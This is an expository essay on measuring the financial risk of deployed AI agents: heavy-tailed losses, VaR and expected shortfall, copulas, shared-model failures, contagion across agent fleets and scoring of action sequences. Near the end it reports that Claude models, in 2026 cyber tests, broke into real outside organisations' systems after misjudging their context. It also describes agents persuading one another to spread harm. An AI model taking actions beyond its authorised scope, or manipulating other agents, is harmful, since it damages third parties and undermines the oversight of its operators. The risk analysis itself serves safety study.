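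They preferred the g-and-h distribution, which reshapes a bell curve using one parameter for skew (g) and another for tail weight (h). It fitted the data from all seven banks well, and the median capital estimate was only 0.79% of assets. When h is positive, this distribution also becomes a power law far out in the tail, with an index of 1/h. Both methods can therefore produce a heavy tail while giving enormously different estimates of how heavy it is.

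Part of the disagreement comes from how Dutta and Perry judged the models. They wanted a good statistical fit and a realistic capital estimate, which they defined as less than 3% of assets, a limit they admit was arbitrary. That limit favours models with lighter tails. But they also cite simulations in which peaks over threshold made lognormal losses look much heavier-tailed than they were, even in fairly large samples, so an estimate below 1 can come from losses with a finite mean. The bank data are strong evidence of heavy tails but much weaker evidence of infinite means.

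### What an infinite mean does to averages

As a company records more losses, their average approaches the true mean if that mean is finite, but never settles at any value if the mean is infinite. If the tail index is 0.8, ten times as many records will typically raise the average by about 78%, because a longer record is likely to include a much larger loss. The average can still look stable during a long period without a very large loss. Every set of records has a finite average, so a company can't rule out an infinite mean by averaging its recorded losses.

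When losses have an infinite mean, adding up the expected losses of individual actions is useless because the total is infinite. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) points out that expected shortfall is also infinite for such losses, while VaR remains finite and can still be used to rank exposures.

Diversification stops reducing VaR when losses are heavy-tailed enough. Suppose two independent businesses each suffer ten Pareto losses a year, with a minimum loss of $10,000 and a tail index of 0.8. Each has a 99.9% VaR of about $1 billion, but their combined VaR is about $2.4 billion, so adding the separate figures would understate it by about $400 million. With a tail index of 2, the separate figures would add up to about $2 million, and the combined VaR would be only about $1.4 million.

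### Why pooling can raise risk

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that sharing losses, which usually reduces a company's risk, increases it when the losses are independent and identically Pareto distributed with a tail index of 1 or below. For any amount above the minimum loss, a company that holds shares of several such losses, with the shares adding up to one, is more likely to have a total loss that exceeds that amount than a company that keeps one whole loss.

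For example, two companies might each face one loss with a tail index of 1 and a minimum of $10,000. Alone, each has a 10% chance of losing more than $100,000. If they split both losses equally, each company's share exceeds $100,000 whenever either loss exceeds $190,000, because the other loss is at least $10,000. The chance of this is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%. Pairs of moderate losses, such as $110,000 each, raise the total chance of a share above $100,000 to 11.5%. Splitting also raises each company's chance of losing more than $20,000 from 50% to 64%.

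Pooling makes each company suffer more losses but reduces its share of each one. For very large losses, the smaller shares outweigh the higher frequency only if the mean loss is finite. If ten companies pool losses with a tail index of 0.8, each becomes about 58% more likely to lose more than a given very large amount. With a tail index of 2, each would be about a tenth as likely to do so. The same would apply to a company that divided a task among ten independently built agents, if each agent's losses were a tenth as large as those of one agent doing the whole task, but just as frequent.

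In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) extend these results to more realistic portfolios by allowing the number of losses to be random, as in the loss distribution approach. They also find that companies gain nothing by sharing such losses among themselves, but may gain by passing them to an outsider with a greater tolerance for risk.

The losses need not all have the same tail index. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, give an example of three independent Pareto losses, with indices 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for which the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs at every confidence level. Mohammed extends the result to some losses that share a common shock, and proves that the VaR of the total can exceed the sum at every level only if at least two of the losses have infinite means.

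### Real losses have limits

Real losses are finite, because a company can lose only what it owns and what it can be made to pay, and the world contains a finite amount of money. Mohammed shows that if every loss has an upper limit, the VaR of the total cannot exceed the sum of the separate VaRs at all confidence levels at once. The strictest version of the result therefore applies to no real portfolio.

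However, a very high limit changes little in practice. Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that a similar argument against diversification holds for capped losses if the caps are high enough. Suppose each loss in the two-company example is capped at $1 billion. Pooling still raises the chance of losing more than any amount between $10,000 and $500 million, because one large loss can still push both companies' shares above that amount. It lowers the chance only for amounts above roughly $500 million, where even a loss at the cap is not enough by itself.

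A cap also makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the cap. With a tail index of 0.8 and a minimum of $10,000, the average loss is $460,000 if the cap is $1 billion, about $750,000 if it is $10 billion and nearly $2 million if it is $1 trillion. A company's records will rarely include a loss near any of these caps, so the records provide little help in choosing one.

A low cap that the company can enforce is much more useful. If no loss could exceed $100,000, the average loss would be $19,000 with a tail index of 2 and $39,000 with an index of 0.8, so being wrong about the index would matter far less. Spending limits could cap losses from some payment errors, but there is no obvious equivalent for a leak of customer records.

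### What is known about agent losses

No public dataset appears to contain enough monetary losses from agents to estimate a tail index. The closest may be the catalogue in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026, compiled from public reports. In 336 of them a generative AI system took an action, and 81 of those cases involved actual harm. Many of the others were research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that the 24% share with actual harm describes their collection, not the risk of deploying an agent.

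Even 81 reliable dollar amounts would not be enough to estimate the tail index α precisely. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard formula in which an estimate of 1/α from n losses above the threshold has a standard error of about (1 + 1/α)/√n. If all 81 losses were in the tail and the estimated index was 1, the 95% confidence interval for α would run from about 0.7 to 1.8. In the Pareto example, those two values give 99.9% VaRs of about $5.5 billion and $1.8 million.

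*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a larger collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates about 1,500 incidents on ten kinds of harm. These ratings are ordinal, so they don't provide the ratios between losses needed to estimate a tail index.

Losses from ordinary software can at least suggest what sizes are possible. Xu and colleagues checked their simulated losses against public cases ranging from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. They state that they did not use these cases to estimate how often agents cause such losses.

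Nagaraj and Lee calculate severity as the magnitude of the harm multiplied by (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. A capable attacker hides the evidence and interferes with repairs, so ψ tends to be lowest when the magnitude is highest, which is a reason to expect a heavy tail. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of catching a $10,000 mistake and a 95% chance of then repairing it. The expected cost is $1,450. If the chances for a $10 million attack are 30% and 50%, the expected cost is $8.5 million, which is nearly 6,000 times as much even though the attack is only 1,000 times as large.

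*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising, and warns that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed". Rising maximum losses are weak evidence for this, because greater use tends to produce a larger maximum loss even if the tail index stays the same.

Researchers have measured tails in the outputs of language models, but these measurements can't replace data on losses. Zhou used a classifier to score the toxicity of four models' responses to 30,000 prompts each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw scores gave tail indices between about 0.8 and 1.1, which would suggest infinite or barely finite means, but a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a tail that heavy. The heavy tails disappeared when Zhou rescaled the scores so that they no longer bunched against the limit. Action scores from 1 to 10 also have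 a limit, so a tail index fitted to them would be just as misleading.

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) rated the factual errors of 21 models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. Two models had the same error rate, 58.6%, but slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. The slope measures how quickly errors become rarer with each extra point of severity, so the model with the lower slope had a larger share of severe errors.

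Converting these slopes into tail indices requires knowing how much the loss grows with each point, and the scale doesn't provide this because it defines points by how misleading an answer is. If each point meant a tenfold increase in loss, and the pattern continued beyond the top of the scale, the slopes would be the tail indices, and only the first model would have an infinite mean loss. With a hundredfold increase per point, the indices would be half the slopes, and both models would have infinite mean losses.

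Srivastava recommends reporting VaR or expected shortfall only when there is a defensible loss distribution, and using stress scenarios otherwise. For most agent deployments today, that would mean estimating the loss from specific disasters, such as the failure of a component that every agent shares, without claiming to know the 99.9% VaR.

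## Dependence between failures

Most calculations so far have treated failures as independent. However, agents often share a model, tool or supplier, and a fault in one of these can make many agents fail together. This dependence does not change the expected loss, but it can make the worst years far worse.

### One fault and 1,000 deployments

Suppose a supplier runs an agent for 1,000 customers, and each deployment has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 deployments fail each year, and more than 21 fail in fewer than one year in 1,000. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

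Now suppose that a shared fault occurs about once in 2,000 years and makes every deployment fail. Each deployment's total chance of failure stays at 1% if its chance in any other year is 0.95%.

The correlation between two deployments reflects how much more often they fail together than independent ones would. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each fails with probability p,

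correlation = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

With the shared fault, two deployments both fail in about 0.059% of years, compared with 0.01% if they were independent, so the correlation between their failures is about 0.05.

A very different fault can produce the same correlation. Suppose that in one year out of 20, a bad model update raises each deployment's chance of failure to 10.7%, and in all other years the chance is 0.49%. Each deployment still has an overall chance of 1%, and the correlation is again 0.05.

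| | Independent | Total fault, 1 year in 2,000 | Partial fault, 1 year in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average failures a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% VaR | 18 | 17 | 115 |
| 99.9% VaR | 21 | 21 | 127 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 22 | 511 | 131 |

The total fault doesn't change the 99.9% VaR, because it occurs less often than one year in 1,000. It lowers the 99% VaR by one, since ordinary years are slightly better. Only the expected shortfall reflects the added risk. A supplier with ten years of records would have a 99.5% chance of never having seen the fault and would probably estimate the correlation at about zero.

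### Copulas and tail dependence

A correlation averages over all outcomes, so it can't show whether the extreme ones coincide. Modellers describe the full pattern with a copula, a function that links the separate distributions of several losses into one joint distribution. For two losses Y₁ and Y₂,

P(Y₁ ≤ y₁ and Y₂ ≤ y₂) = C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂))

where F₁ and F₂ convert each loss into its percentile and C is the copula. A $50,000 payment error and a $2 million data leak might both be at the 99th percentile for their own kind of loss, and the copula determines how often two such losses occur together. Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *Dynamic operational risk*, cite a theorem that Sklar published in 1959, which guarantees exactly one copula for any joint distribution of continuous losses. A modeller can therefore choose a distribution for each loss and then choose the dependence between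 them separately.

The upper tail dependence coefficient, λ, measures whether extreme losses coincide. If U₁ and U₂ are the percentiles of the two losses, written as numbers from 0 to 1, then

λ = the limit of P(U₁ > q, given U₂ > q) as q approaches 1

If λ is 0.25, an extreme loss in one place comes with an equally extreme loss in the other about a quarter of the time, however extreme the losses are.

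The two most common copulas give very different values. A Gaussian copula takes its dependence from normal variables with correlation ρ, and *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its λ as 0. A t copula starts with the same normal variables but divides them all by one shared random number. When that number is close to zero, all the variables become extreme at once. *The t copula with Multiple Parameters of Degrees of Freedom* (2007) gives the formula

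λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, with lower values meaning more joint extremes, and T is the cumulative probability for a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. If ρ is 0.5 and ν is 4, the number in brackets is −1.29, T is 0.127 and λ is about 0.25. Even if ρ is 0, λ is about 0.08, so two losses can have no correlation and still tend to reach extremes together.

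The table gives the probability that one loss exceeds a given percentile if the other does, with ρ = 0.5 for both copulas.

| Percentile | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that a tail dependence coefficient of 0 doesn't mean that large losses are independent. Under the Gaussian copula, a joint extreme at the 99.9% level is 54 times as likely as it would be under independence.

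Regulators still thought the Gaussian copula too optimistic. Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues (2020), in *Operational risk dependencies*, report that the European Banking Authority barred banks from using it in their operational risk models, shortly before the Basel Committee dropped those models altogether. This working party of British actuaries thinks people can overstate the weakness, because a Gaussian copula with a strong correlation can produce more joint extremes than another copula with a weak one, and the correlations are often subjective anyway. Their argument holds at the 99.9% level, where raising the Gaussian correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 gives 26%, the same as the t copula in the table, but the two would differ again at more extreme levels.

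Data are unlikely to show which copula is right. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) finds that Gaussian copulas whose correlation changes over time can have a tail dependence coefficient λ of 0 and still be virtually impossible to distinguish in practice from copulas with tail dependence. The chance of a joint loss at the 99% or 99.9% level therefore matters more to a company than λ, which describes only the limit.

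### Where dependence can enter

The loss distribution approach separates the number of losses from their size, so a modeller has to decide which of these depend on each other. Peters and colleagues describe several choices.

Counts can depend on each other through a common shock, one event that causes losses in several cells at once. For two cells,

N₁ = M₁ + M₀ and N₂ = M₂ + M₀

where M₁ and M₂ count the events that affect only one cell and M₀ counts the shared events. If all three are independent Poisson counts, the correlation between N₁ and N₂ is the shared rate divided by the square root of the product of the two total rates. Two cells with 10 failures a year each, two of them shared, have a correlation of 0.2. If the shared event happens only once in 50 years, the correlation is 0.002, even though that event might be the one that ruins the company.

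Dependence between loss sizes is harder to interpret because it requires pairing the losses in one cell with those in another. A modeller could pair them in order, correlating the first loss of the year in one cell with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. There is no sensible way to pair them if one cell has 10,000 losses a year and the other has one a century, as with the slips and severe failures in the invented fleet.

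A copula can also link the yearly totals directly. This method is simple to set up because it needs only the distribution of each cell's total. Peters and colleagues object that it discards the timing of individual losses, which matters when an insurance policy covers some of them. They also object that a bank has too few yearly totals to estimate the correlations well.

Peters and colleagues prefer to let the underlying rates and typical sizes vary from year to year, driven by common causes such as new technology or changes in the law. The simplest version is a single-factor model:

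Yᵢ = ρᵢ × Ω + √(1 − ρᵢ²) × Wᵢ

Here Ω is a normal variable that affects every cell, Wᵢ is a separate normal variable for cell i, and ρᵢ determines how strongly cell i responds to Ω. The model converts each Yᵢ into that cell's failure rate or typical loss for the year. Once Ω is known, the cells are independent. With 56 cells and one rate for each, the model needs 56 values of ρᵢ instead of 1,540 pairwise correlations.

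A common-shock model suits an outage or a faulty update that stops every agent at once. A single-factor model is better for a gradual cause, such as a year in which attackers become more active and every agent's failure rate rises by a different amount.

Correlations calculated from records can make either kind of dependence look weaker than it is. Kelliher and colleagues simulated five risks, each with a 10% chance of a loss, linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between the numbers of losses was about 0.25. The gap grows as losses become rarer, and the correlation between counts would be about 0.12 with a 1% chance of a loss and about 0.05 with a 0.1% chance. A modeller who used one of these lower figures as the copula's correlation would underestimate how often losses coincide.

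### What bank losses show

The evidence from banks is mixed. Cope and Antonini's *Observed correlations and dependencies among operational losses in the ORX consortium database* compared quarterly loss totals across an international group of banks and found little evidence of strong correlation between cells and only slight evidence of tail dependence.

Brechmann, Czado and Paterlini (2014), in *Flexible dependence modeling of operational risk losses*, reached a similar view from the records of 33 Italian banking groups between January 2003 and June 2011. They used weekly totals and allowed for the many weeks in which a category had no losses. Dependence between types of event was generally weak, although some pairs looked more closely linked. Modelling this dependence explicitly reduced estimated capital by up to 38% compared with adding the VaRs of the separate categories.

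*Correlations and Systemic Risk in Operational Losses of the U.S. Banking Industry* (Abdymomunov and Ergen, 2016) examined tail losses using data that American banks had reported to their supervisors. The median correlation between the main types of loss within a bank was around 30%, and at some banks it exceeded 50%. Earlier studies had usually found 5% to 10%.

These results may be less contradictory than they seem. Most records are of small, frequent losses, and Kelliher and colleagues warn that such losses can have different causes from large ones. Everyday processing errors and card fraud may be unrelated, but one badly installed computer system could cause both mass processing errors and a large cyber theft. Conversely, careless hiring might increase both clerical errors and petty theft, while large losses from a system failure and a rogue trader are unrelated. A correlation estimated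 from routine losses can therefore be too low or too high for tail losses. The American study is the better guide to bad years because it measured tail losses directly.

Even data on large losses can overstate dependence. In *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data*, Aulbach, Bayer and Falk (2012) fitted a t copula to yearly loss totals for commercial and retail banking, using publicly reported losses above $100,000 from around the world. The fitted copula had a correlation of 0.76 and 8.64 degrees of freedom, which implies a λ of about 0.28, far stronger dependence than in the Italian records. But each year supplies only one pair of totals, and if the press reported more losses of every kind over time, both totals would have risen together even if the underlying losses were unrelated.

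Aulbach and colleagues then replaced only the joint tail of the copula. Expected shortfall rose clearly, while VaR barely changed up to the 99.9% level. The direction is plausible, but the size of the increase is unreliable. Their fitted tail for retail banking has an index of about 0.98, so its true expected shortfall is infinite, and any simulated figure depends on which enormous losses the simulation happened to draw.

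Agent developers would face the same problem with their own logs. Two agents might make unrelated small mistakes every day for a year and still fail together if their shared model provider had an outage. For this reason, Kelliher and colleagues consider expert judgement essential. One method they suggest is to list the causes that could affect each risk and assume a higher correlation between risks that share more causes.

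### Why adding VaRs is not the worst case

Basel II required banks to calculate VaR for each category of operational risk and add the results. A bank could use its own correlations instead if it convinced its supervisor that they were sound, including in periods of stress. Banks had a strong incentive to find low correlations, which usually reduced the capital they had to hold.

Adding the categories' 99.9% VaRs gives the 99.9% VaR of the total loss if the losses are perfectly dependent, or comonotone. All the categories then have their worst year at the same time, their second-worst year at the same time, and so on. Other kinds of dependence can make the total VaR higher than this sum, although Brechmann and colleagues observe that banks often saw perfect dependence as the worst possible case.

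If two agents each have a 0.6% chance of causing a $10 million loss in a year and otherwise cause no loss, the 99% VaR of each is zero, because more than 99% of years have no loss. The sum of the VaRs is therefore also zero.

| When the losses occur | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR of the total | 99% expected shortfall of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same year | 0.6% | $0 | $12 million |
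| Independently | 1.2% | $10 million | $10.04 million |
| Never in the same year | 1.2% | $10 million | $10 million |

Perfect dependence concentrates the losses in fewer years, all beyond the point that VaR measures. Spreading the losses out puts a loss in more than 1% of years, which raises VaR to $10 million. The same effect made the 99% VaR of the 1,000 deployments slightly lower with the total fault than without it. The rule also fails when tails are very heavy, as with the two independent businesses whose combined VaR exceeded the sum of their separate VaRs by about $400 million.

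For expected shortfall, perfect dependence is the worst case. Each agent's 99% expected shortfall is $6 million, and the combined figure reaches the $12 million sum only when both losses always fall in the same year. A company that doesn't know how its agents' losses depend on each other can therefore add their expected shortfalls to get an upper limit, provided each figure is right.

The limit may be much too high. Kelliher and colleagues simulated seven risks, each with a 25% chance of a loss, using a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 25%. At the 99.5% level, the combined capital was 52% below the sum of the separate amounts. The reduction fell to 44% when they doubled the size of severe losses, and to 31% when they divided losses among the risks based on real bank data, in which one category accounted for 61% of the total.

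### Attacks that make everything worse at once

Dependence can also arise within a single loss estimate. Nagaraj and Lee split the expected harm from one episode into three factors:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

They based this on the formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount outstanding. Severity is the size of the harm after any detection and repair. Blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts or records. Nagaraj and Lee recommend measuring the reach under attack, because an attacker can use permissions that normally go unused.

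If each of T steps has the same independent chance h of a harmful action, the formula for the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly remark that doubling T raises this probability "super-linearly" when h is small. The formula is concave in T, so each extra step adds less than the one before. With h at 0.4%, the probability is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24, slightly less than double. Growth is nearly proportional when h is small, but never faster. Risk can grow faster than episode length if h rises during the episode, but this formula keeps h constant.

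The larger problem is that an attack raises all three factors together. For any two factors X and Y,

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the factors tend to be high at the same time. Multiplying the averages leaves it out.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulated customer sessions, this omission accounts for the gap between the $838 estimate and the true average of $1,775. The gap is wider in the tail, where the 99% VaR was $16,764, about nine times the true average, and the 99.9% VaR was $373,084, about 210 times the true average. Part of that tail came from irreversible transfers with a median of $80,000, which had a 0.5% chance of occurring in a normal session and a 10% chance in an attacked one.

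Attacks hit only 3% of the sessions, but those sessions made up 98% of the worst 1%. About a third of attacked sessions were in that worst group, compared with about one in 5,000 of the others. An average over all sessions therefore describes neither kind well. Reporting normal and attacked sessions separately would be more useful, although it requires an estimate of how often attacks occur.

The simulation used a single factor to decide which sessions were attacked. Session i came under attack when

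√r × F + √(1 − r) × εᵢ < the 3% point of the normal distribution

where F is common to all sessions, εᵢ is specific to one, and r is 0.55. At the median value of F, only about 0.25% of sessions are attacked. In the worst 1% of cases for F, more than 40% are. These two rates are consistent with an average of 3%, but they would mean very different days for a security team.

Nagaraj and Lee also tested how changes in the attacks affected limits on the harm from a single session. Doubling the attack rate broke the limit on financial losses. Raising r from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of the limits, because r affects only how many sessions go wrong together, not the range of outcomes for any one session. A company that monitors each session separately could therefore miss a large increase in the risk of many sessions going wrong together.

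### Agents that share a model

To measure the effect on a fleet, Nagaraj and Lee calculated how much capital each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. They excluded irreversible harm because they don't think capital can compensate for it.

| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 |

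The expected loss was $59 per agent. With independent agents, good and bad results largely cancel out, so the capital per agent falls most of the way to that average. With a shared model, the capital per agent is still about a third of that for a single agent, and five times that for an independent fleet.

All the parameters are illustrative, including the strength of the link between agents, so neither the dollar amounts nor the factor of five is an estimate for real systems. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such figures from real deployments the central open problem. Agents on the same model can also differ in their instructions, tools and permissions, so a fault that causes one to fail may not affect another.

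They do prove that a shared fault sets a minimum that a larger fleet cannot remove. Suppose that a common shock with probability p costs each agent an amount M on average, and that each agent also has its own independent losses with mean μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent at level q approaches

M × p / (1 − q) + μ

as long as p is no greater than 1 − q. The expected loss per agent is only M × p + μ. In the example of 1,000 deployments with a total fault once in 2,000 years, the 99% expected shortfall is about 68 failures, or 6.8% of the deployments. With a million deployments it would be 5.9%, and no further growth would bring it below that. If the failures were independent, it would fall from 1.9% to about 1.0%.

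Failures can also spread from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. The product c × q is the branching ratio, β. If β is below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share S of the fleet, where S is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e^(−β × S)

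Suppose each agent has ten links. If the chance of transmission is 5%, β is 0.5 and the average outbreak affects two agents. If the chance is 15%, β is 1.5 and an outbreak can reach 58% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups of equal size would limit an outbreak from one agent to about 5.8% of the fleet. Using different models can also lower the chance of transmission, because an attack that works on one may fail on another.

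Agents that read each other's messages can spread harm without any technical flaw, because one agent can persuade another to act. Under a condition on how infectious a persuaded agent is, the branching ratios for technical attacks and persuasion add up. A fleet with ratios of 0.7 for technical attacks and 0.5 for persuasion has a total of 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of its agents. A reviewer who checked only the technical links would find 0.7 and wrongly conclude that outbreaks stay small.

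Nagaraj and Lee prove that if agents copy each other more in some conditions than in others, the fleet has a shared risk even when every agent runs a different model and their individual faults are independent.

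## Harm that comes from a sequence of actions

Dependence can also arise within a single episode, when one action determines whether a later one causes harm. Suppose a clinic's agent reads a patient's record, saves a summary and emails it to the patient. A scoring tool rates reading the record 3 out of 10 and emailing the summary 2. On Monday the agent handles two patients correctly. On Tuesday it sends two patients each other's summaries, and each disclosure costs the clinic $50,000.

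| Day | First episode | Second episode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reads Smith's record, emails Smith | Reads Jones's record, emails Jones | $0 |
| Tuesday | Reads Smith's record, emails Jones | Reads Jones's record, emails Smith | $100,000 |

The two days' logs contain the same four actions, so a sum, a mean, a maximum or the formula for the probability of at least one failure will give both days the same result, whatever scores the tool assigns.

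### Why isolated scores cannot determine the loss

Write an episode as a path of actions, τ = (a₁, a₂, …, a_n), and its loss as L(τ). A tool that rates actions in isolation gives each one a score s(a), and a roll-up rule g combines the scores:

estimate = g(s(a₁), s(a₂), …, s(a_n))

If two paths have the same list of scores but different losses, any rule g that estimates loss from the scores alone must be wrong about at least one of them. This is true even if g takes the order of the scores into account. In the clinic example, reading Smith's record and then emailing Smith has scores (3, 2). Reading Jones's record and then emailing Smith has the same scores, but could disclose Jones's information to Smith. Finer scores could distinguish the two paths only by encoding the patients' names, and g would then be matching names rather than combining risks.

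The scores can still be right on average. If the agent picks the wrong recipient in one episode out of 1,000, the expected loss is $50 per episode. Assigning $50 to every email gives the correct expected total of $5 million for 100,000 episodes. But the scores can't be used to identify the 100 or so emails that caused harm. If an update made mix-ups ten times as common, the expected total would rise to $50 million, but every score would stay the same.

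### Scoring an action in light of its history

Addition works again if each score takes account of everything that came before. Let V_i be the episode's expected loss given its first i actions, and V₀ the expected loss before it starts. Score each action by the change it makes, V_i − V_(i−1). Then

V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_n − V_(n−1)) = V_n

All the other terms cancel, and V_n equals L(τ) if the loss is certain once the episode ends. In the clinic, V₀ is $50, and reading a record leaves it unchanged. Emailing the right patient then scores −$50 and emailing the wrong one scores $49,950, so the totals, including V₀, are $0 and $50,000. Scoring is now the hard part because it requires the full history and sound judgement of what it implies.

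*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the AURA scoring framework, tested how agents respond when the context changes. A command to shut down a computer at midnight might interrupt a video edit or switch off an intensive care monitor. The researchers took 157 recorded runs and changed one feature at a time, such as how many people an action would affect. They then asked 20 models for the next action in 1,249 test cases, and a panel of language models judged whether each action was safe.

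When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. An agent can behave exactly as before and still cause harm, because nobody is left to catch an error such as a mistaken payment. The judges had a written explanation of the risk in each case, which a monitor in a live deployment would not have.

### Accepting or rejecting whole episodes

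A score for the complete episode can reflect every combination of steps, but it comes too late to prevent harm along the way. Opoku and Banahene's method, ToolChain-CRC, decides which runs to accept and intervenes in the others, for example by repeating a search or calling in a person.

The default run score is the formula for at least one failure, although a developer can use a weighted mean instead. To choose the highest score that the system will accept, λ, auditors go through n past runs and label each step from 0 (sound) to 1 (failed). The at-least-one-failure formula turns these labels into a failure label for the run. A run's accepted loss is its failure label if its score is at most λ, and zero if the system intervenes. The method picks the largest λ for which

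(1 + total accepted loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 499 audited runs and a target of 8%, λ can rise until the accepted runs include 39 complete failures.

The expected accepted loss of the next run is guaranteed to be at most α. The proof treats each complete run as one observation, so the steps within a run can depend on each other. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future runs would not change their joint distribution.

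The target limits how many runs are accepted and then fail as a share of all runs, not as a share of accepted runs. If the system accepted only 100 of the 499 audited runs, 39 of those 100 could fail without exceeding the target. The target also does not account for severity, because no run can have a loss above 1. A target of one in a million would require at least 999,999 audited runs, and with exactly that many, none could be an accepted failure.

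The default failure label has the same weakness as isolated scores, because an auditor who labelled each of the clinic's steps separately would find nothing wrong on Tuesday. Auditors can label whole episodes instead, since the proof works for any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the complete run. But if one episode in 1,000 contained a mix-up and the target was 8%, the method could still accept every run.

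Opoku and Banahene tested the method with a target of 8%, using simulated tasks and questions from a public reading-comprehension dataset. They then made conditions worse than in the audited runs, for example by making searches less reliable. The table gives the share of runs under these worse conditions that each method accepted but that failed. The last column gives ToolChain-CRC's interventions over the whole test.

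| Test | Scoring only the final answer | Scoring the run, no adjustment for change | ToolChain-CRC | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% |
| Harder mix of search and tool tasks | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.2% |
| Finding supporting passages | 31.7% | About 0% | About 0% | 68.6% |
| Question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |

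Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run instead of the final answer, because a fluent answer can be based on the wrong document. The drawback was that this led to interventions in more than half of the runs in every test. But scoring only the final answer also led to interventions in 45% to 75% of runs, and it still missed the target.

Changed conditions break the assumption of exchangeability. ToolChain-CRC therefore gives more weight to audited runs that resemble current ones and calculates a margin for the remaining difference and for sampling error. The margin assumes that runs with similar recorded features carry similar risk. In one test the median margin was 0.675, more than eight times the target, although the measured risk was 0.003. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a warning to intervene more often or audit new runs, not as a guarantee.

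ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm that can stop a run before the final answer. Its proof limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real problem.

### Chains of agents

A workflow can also chain several agents together, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* studies how to choose among such chains to limit tail losses. It defines a chain's loss as the largest loss any of its agents incurs, and looks for the chain with the lowest VaR or expected shortfall.

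Testing every chain can take too long, so the algorithm divides the permitted chance of a bad outcome among the agents. Suppose a chain of two agents is allowed to exceed a loss limit in at most 1% of runs. If each agent exceeds it in at most 0.5% of runs, the chain meets the target however the failures depend on each other, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound).

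If the agents failed independently, the chain would exceed the limit in 0.9975% of runs, almost exactly the 1% bound. If they always failed together, it would do so in 0.5% of runs, half the bound. The paper's proof that the method is close to optimal assumes independent losses, but the method also worked with moderately correlated losses in tests on simulated control tasks.

Taking the maximum of the agents' losses misses harm that they cause only in combination. If one clinic agent wrote the summaries and another sent the emails, each could have a loss of zero on its own trace, so the chain's loss would also be zero. A loss function for the whole chain could include Tuesday's mix-up, but the algorithm relies on splitting the loss by agent.

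### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and each model misjudged its context.

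| Model | What it assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | It was the real internet |
| An internal research model | Nearby systems were targets for other contestants | They belonged to unrelated organisations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as the target was part of the exercise | The company had no connection to it |
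| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside party's machine was part of the exercise | It was not |

Breaking into a system was either the assigned task or an intrusion into an outside company, depending on whether the system was real, whether the exercise covered it and whether its owner had given permission. A record of one action will often contain none of these facts.

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. Its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. The classifiers would have prevented the harm, but only by stopping the legitimate exercise too. Because they flag so much, Anthropic does not use them in such tests.

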